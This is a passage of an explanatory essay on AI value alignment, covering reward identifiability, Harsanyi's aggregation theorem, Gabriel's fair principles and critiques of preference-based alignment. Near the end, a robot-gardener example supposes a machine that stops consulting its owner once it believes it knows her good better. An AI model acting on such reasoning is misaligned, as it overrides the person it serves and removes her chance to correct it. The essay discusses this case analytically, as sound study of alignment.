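| | Reward for what she does | Reward for the alternative | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rational** | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward |
| **Anti-rational** | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward |
| **No preferences** | 0 | 0 | Follows the rule "umbrella if wet, none if dry" |

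All three predict the same behaviour whatever the weather, so watching her for longer won't help. Asking her won't help either, because her answer is also behaviour, and an anti-rational Rosa would give whichever answer served her worst. *Any* reward function is compatible with her behaviour, because one can always invent a planner that turns that function into what she does.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that in physics, if two theories make identical predictions, we can use either of them. But a machine built to help Rosa has to do more than predict her behaviour. On a wet morning it should hand her the umbrella if she is rational and hide it if she is anti-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how badly such a machine could go wrong by its *regret*, the gap between the reward it achieves and the most it could have achieved. Whatever the machine does, some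 reward function that fits Rosa's behaviour gives it at least half the maximum possible regret.

### Why the simplest account doesn't help

Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits the data, and the account of Rosa as anti-rational looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs its planner and reward function.

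Any account that fits Rosa must contain her policy, because applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy. So no account can be much shorter than the policy. The account without preferences is the policy plus an instruction to follow it whatever the rewards are. The rational account in the table is the policy, a line that gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does, and an instruction to take the highest reward. Both are about as short as an account can be. Adding a minus sign to both the reward function and the planner turns any account into its opposite and makes it barely longer.

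The account we want of Rosa's behaviour is probably longer. It would include that she wants to be healthy but is addicted to cigarettes, and that an irrelevant number influenced what she paid for a box of chocolates. (In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods.) It would also have to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. A rule that favours short accounts would instead favour one in which Rosa wanted to do everything she did, including smoking.

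Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claims about the short accounts and the minus signs for programming languages in which a few basic operations are easy to write. In a language contrived for the purpose, the sensible account could be the shortest. They only conjecture that the sensible account is longer, and they support this by showing how much people disagree about what counts as a mistake. For example, a 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. But the result about minus signs is enough to defeat the appeal to simplicity, because it implies that we can't use simplicity to distinguish what Rosa wants from its opposite.

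Armstrong and Mindermann call their theorem an instance of the is-ought problem, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". The comparison is a little loose, because whether Rosa wants a cigarette is a fact about her, and nothing follows yet about what anyone ought to do. There could also be evidence of what she wants besides her behaviour, such as how her brain works. The comparison fits better when we have to decide what counts as a mistake. Rosa enjoys smoking and has twice tried to stop. Last month she threw away a packet of cigarettes, and this morning she lit one. Two people who knew every fact about her could disagree about which act went against her preferences, and a machine's answer would determine whether it bought her cigarettes.

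### Assuming that people are roughly rational

People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to people too, so people must share some assumptions that didn't come from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a machine given a few of them and enough data could infer the rest.

One approach is to build known biases into the program's model of people. Suppose Rosa plans every night to be asleep by eleven and then watches television until one. A program that assumes noisy rationality will infer that she values television more than sleep. Owain Evans and colleagues wrote programs that also allowed for particular errors, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and inferred these errors together with the preferences. Such a program could infer that Rosa values sleep but gives in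 to temptation. It will still misread any error its designers left out, so Rohin Shah and colleagues suggested in 2019 that machines should learn people's biases along with their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann praise an early attempt in which the model of the planner starts out noisily rational and then adapts to fit a person who makes systematic errors. The starting point matters because it builds in the assumption that people are more or less trying to get what they want.

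Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to assume *resource rationality*, which means that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. For example, a beginner at chess who loses her queen probably wanted to win but couldn't look far enough ahead. This assumption seems to exclude the anti-rational account, because finding the worst move takes as much thought as finding the best one. A shortage of time therefore can't explain why someone would reliably choose the worst move. Armstrong and Mindermann are more doubtful about a related idea, that our biases would have been optimal in the environment where humans evolved. They say it wrongly assumes that human goals are roughly equivalent to reproductive success.

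Modest assumptions are probably enough to rule out absurd accounts of Rosa's preferences, such as that she wants to get wet. Choosing among the reasonable accounts is harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give more weight to decisions people make after longer deliberation, which favours Rosa's decision to throw the packet away. That is a humane choice, but someone who thought that cautious people talk themselves out of what they really want would choose differently, and Rosa's behaviour fits both views.

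### Adding people's preferences together

Suppose a machine somehow had the right utility function for everyone. It would still have to decide what to do when people wanted different things. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to leave it little choice. The theorem has three main premises:

1. Each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. The machine's ranking on behalf of the whole group satisfies them too.
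3. If everyone prefers x to y, the machine ranks x above y, and if everyone is indifferent, so is the machine.

Everyone must also agree on the probabilities. The machine's utility function must then be a weighted sum of people's utility functions,

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

in which the weights are the same for every outcome. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, but later authors have proved the theorem in several other ways. It is also fairly robust, since *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that the conclusion holds approximately when the premises nearly hold.

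Suppose Ann and Bob share a garden. They can plant only flowers (A), only vegetables (B), or some of each (C):

| | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: flowers** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **B: vegetables** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **C: some of each** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3 |

To see why the machine has to add utilities, suppose that a coin toss between A and B gives Ann and Bob an expected utility of 0.5 each, and that a dull garden gives each of them exactly 0.5 for certain. Both are indifferent between the toss and the dull garden, so the machine must be indifferent too. Because the machine maximises expected value, it values the toss at the average of its values for A and B, and it must value the dull garden the same. The same reasoning applies to every other gamble, and only a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities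 meets this requirement in all cases.

The theorem does not determine the weights. With equal weights the machine chooses C, and with weights of 4 and 1 it chooses A. It chooses C only if neither person's weight is more than one and a half times the other's. The machine could know every choice Ann and Bob would ever make, including every gamble they would accept, and the data would be the same whichever weights it used.

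Equal weights have no meaning until someone fixes the units, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. If we multiply Ann's numbers by 4, her preferences stay the same, but A now has the highest total under equal weights.

We could fix the units by giving everyone 0 for their worst outcome and 1 for their best. But suppose the only question is whether a man wears a mask, which would slightly inconvenience him but keep a woman nearby from becoming severely ill. Each of them stands to lose exactly 1 on this scale, so the machine would score the decision as a tie. Most people would say that her illness matters more, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say the same of a similar case. But that judgment compares two people, and neither person's choices can provide such a comparison. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) also stresses that adding up utilities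 requires comparisons between people.

Harsanyi defended equal weights by imagining someone with an equal chance of being anybody. If she might turn out to be Ann or Bob, her expected utility is 0.6 with C and only 0.5 with A or B. Rawls used a similar thought experiment but reached a different conclusion. Suppose a fourth garden would give Ann 1 and Bob 0.3. By Harsanyi's reasoning it is better than C, because its average is 0.65, but C is better under a rule, in the spirit of Rawls, that puts the worst-off person first. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) notes that Harsanyi and Rawls each thought everyone would agree to his principle, and that critics have asked how anyone could know this. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* derives equal weights from a new theorem, but the theorem needs a condition beyond Harsanyi's premises, and someone who wanted unequal weights could reject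 that condition.

### What the numbers measure

Harsanyi believed his theorem was a strong argument for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. His claim provoked a debate that *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) calls "enormous". The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the utilities in the theorem describe how people choose between gambles, and that nothing in the premises connects those utilities to how well off people are.

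Suppose that Ann and Bob, in the garden example, dislike risk, and that the utility each assigns to an outcome is the square root of their well-being in it. A utility of 0.6 then corresponds to a well-being of only 0.36, so C produces a total well-being of 0.72, while A and B each produce 1. Someone who wants the most well-being should choose A or B, although the sum of the utilities is highest for C. Harsanyi's theorem still holds, but the sum no longer represents total well-being, which is what utilitarians care about.

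A defender can say that the right measure of well-being is the one that people's choices between gambles reveal. That may be reasonable, but it is an additional premise. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) provides some support for the critics. It proves that in a setting where Harsanyi's theorem and a parallel theorem for a different kind of utility both hold, the two kinds of utility must coincide. It attributes this to one of Harsanyi's axioms, which is much stronger than it looks.

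Real people also disagree about probabilities, and the theorem fails when they do, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes in applying it to AI. Suppose two farmers can either split a field, with each half worth 6 to the farmer who gets it, or wrestle for the whole field, which is worth 10 to the winner. If each is 80 per cent sure of winning, each expects 8 from wrestling, so both prefer to wrestle. They can't both be right about their chances, and it isn't obvious that a machine should respect an agreement that depends on at least one of them being wrong.

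Developers who combine preferences in practice also choose a rule for doing so, sometimes without noticing. Companies that train language models on human feedback often fit one reward function to many people's ratings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a recent finding that this is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which each voter gives points to the options according to their rank. Suppose three people rank three answers X, Y, Z and two people rank them Y, Z, X. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, Y beats X by 7 points to 6, although most of the voters prefer X. Under majority voting X would win, so the same data would train the model differently.

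### Gabriel's case for fair principles

Even if everyone accepted the method of adding up preferences, we would need a further premise to conclude that the machine ought to do what people prefer. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, thinks we should be reluctant to accept that premise. People sometimes want things that harm them, and some want to control what others do in private or want others to suffer. People who have known only hardship may also ask for very little because they have stopped expecting more, so a machine that served their preferences would help to keep them poor.

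One remedy is for the machine to satisfy the preferences people would have if they were rational and well informed. This would correct many errors, but Gabriel points out that on Hume's view a rational and informed person could still want to harm others. Another is to promote people's real interests, such as health, education and friendship. People agree more about these, but stealing may be in my interest, and a machine would need some way to decide between my interests and yours. Gabriel concludes that a machine should follow moral principles. In practice, the principles people give it can only be somebody's beliefs about what is valuable.

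Someone has to decide whose moral beliefs an AI should follow. Having the machine learn from people doesn't avoid the problem, since someone still has to choose whose behaviour it learns from, and whether to leave out people who behave badly. Gabriel proposes looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. He doesn't think the solution is to find the true moral theory, because he doubts that any current theory is the whole truth. Even if one were, reasonable people would go on disagreeing about it, and whoever built it into a powerful machine would be imposing it on everyone else. He considers three ways of finding fair principles.

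People may already support some of the same principles for different reasons. One person supports human rights because she thinks life is sacred, another because he thinks rights promote welfare, and they can agree to ban torture without settling that dispute. But people can agree on a word while disagreeing about what it means. Gabriel discusses a survey of 84 AI ethics documents, which found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but substantial differences in how these principles were interpreted. Private companies had produced the largest share of the documents, and Africa and South America had little representation.

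We could also ask what people would choose from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and under some human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off people in the world. Or people could vote, or a machine could combine their moral views in some other way. We would still have to choose a rule for combining them, and the economist Kenneth Arrow and his successors have proved that every rule for combining rankings violates at least one of a few mild conditions.

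Gabriel doesn't claim to derive any of this from facts. His argument starts from the conviction that people are free and equal, and a king who believes his family was born to rule could follow every step and still reject the conclusion. The three methods can also conflict. A worldwide vote might go against the priority for the poorest that the veil of ignorance seems to favour, and someone would have to decide which method should prevail. His proposal still has an advantage, because many people who will never agree about what makes a life good do agree that nobody should impose their answer on the rest.

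### Are preferences a good stand-in for values?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to relying on preferences at any of these stages. They argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. A machine learns very little from the fact that someone prefers one report to another. If it also learns that she prefers the report because it is honest, it can apply that reason to reports nobody has written yet.

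They also doubt that people always have a complete ranking of their options. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she is likely to be poor, and moving to a country where she would be secure but have no political freedom. She may think that neither option is better and that they aren't equal either. If so, no utility function represents her preferences exactly, and Harsanyi's first premise doesn't hold for her. A machine that assigned numbers anyway might steer her towards one country before she had made up her mind.

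Researchers may also ask people the wrong question. Suppose they ask whether users would enjoy a program that writes stories that violate copyright, and most people say yes. This may be good evidence of what users would enjoy, but it is poor evidence of whether the program should exist, given the law and the original authors' interests. Similarly, if most people who rate a model's answers don't notice a certain kind of insult, the model will learn to treat that insult as harmless.

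Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should follow norms that suit its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate these norms. A good assistant, for example, would admit when it isn't sure what someone wants, leave hard choices to the person who has to live with them, and refuse to harm others. They think current methods are already closer to this than the usual descriptions suggest, because raters who judge whether an answer is helpful are applying a standard for assistants rather than reporting what they personally want.

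Defenders of preferences can reasonably answer part of this objection. To negotiate norms, people have to compare possible norms and say which they would accept, which looks very much like having preferences about norms. An informed preference might also include the reasons behind it. The dispute would then be about which preferences to use and how much detail to record. But defenders who answer this way give up the simple proposal that a machine should satisfy whatever preferences people have. They also don't explain why a preference should count when the reasons for it are bad.

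Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, develops the critique further with the example of a hospital. Nurses may emphasise the care of the whole patient, while doctors emphasise accurate diagnosis, and a system that learned from their pooled preferences could miss the distinct norms of each profession. Li also describes a proposal by Edelman and colleagues (2025) to give machines "thick" values, which come with enough description and justification for someone to judge whether they should be norms. This could help a machine distinguish something people value from something they are merely addicted to, but people still have to judge whether a justification is good enough. Li warns that when methods ask communities to state their own values, communities with few meetings, organisations or spare evenings will find it harder to take part.

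### Goals given by description

A different proposal is to give the machine a goal such as "do what is good for people" and let it find out what that involves. We may not know what is good for people, but a more intelligent system could investigate. Some philosophers have similarly defined what is right as what an ideal observer would approve of. Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that AI should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would endorse on reflection.

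Goals of this kind are compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because the machine's final goal doesn't change as it learns. If you ask a friend to buy "whatever the doctor prescribed", she may learn at the pharmacy that your request requires buying penicillin. She would have bought something else if the prescription had been different.

A machine that pursues what its makers want to achieve, instead of copying what they do, can correct their factual errors. In 1800, doctors treated many illnesses by bleeding the patient. An intelligent machine built then to do what doctors did would have kept bleeding people, but one built to make patients healthy would have discovered that bleeding usually harmed them and stopped.

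Uncertainty about human preferences can give a machine a reason to consult people. Suppose a robot gardener is 70 per cent sure that its owner would be better off without a hedge. Removing the hedge is worth 10 if the robot is right and −40 if it is wrong, and leaving it is worth 0. Removing it without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5. If the owner knows the answer and asking her subtracts 1, then asking first is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, so the robot asks. It has this reason only as long as it thinks the owner knows something it doesn't, so a machine that believed it understood her good better than she did would have no such reason to ask.

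The difficulty is that the description "good for people" has to pick out something definite. Suppose an old man refuses an operation that would probably give him five more fairly happy years. One machine defines "good for people" as pleasure, a second as getting what one wants when fully informed, and a third as having certain things, such as health and friendship. All three could have all the facts about his body, his feelings and his wishes, and still disagree about whether to persuade him. More research won't settle the disagreement, because they already agree on the facts it could reveal. It is also unclear whether "people" includes those who will be born in a thousand years.

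A moral realist may answer that "good" works like "water". People used the word "water" to refer to H₂O long before anyone knew about hydrogen and oxygen. Perhaps "good" likewise refers to one property, which a superintelligence could find. But chemists could identify water because people agreed about which samples to test. If one person's clearest example of a good life is a long and comfortable one, and another's is a short life in the service of God, it isn't clear which examples the machine should study. The machine might still find the property, if there is one, but people would have trouble checking its answer. If it said that the good required converting everyone into hedonium, we could reject that answer because it conflicts with our own moral beliefs, but then those beliefs would be the final standard.

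A more precisely described goal would make the relevant facts easier to discover, but it might be the wrong goal. A machine told to maximise a country's long-run economic output might learn that free workers are more inventive than slaves and conclude that slavery is a bad policy. That conclusion is decent, but the same goal would have favoured slavery if forced labour had turned out to be more productive. Somebody who thinks slavery would be wrong even then should not give the machine that goal, and they can't learn this from facts about productivity.

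Someone also has to give the machine its goal, since a machine whose goal is to count sand could learn the same facts about people and use them only to get more sand counted. The designers must also decide what "good" means, whose good counts, and how to weigh one person's good against another's. They can leave some of these decisions to the machine, but only by choosing a standard for it to use.
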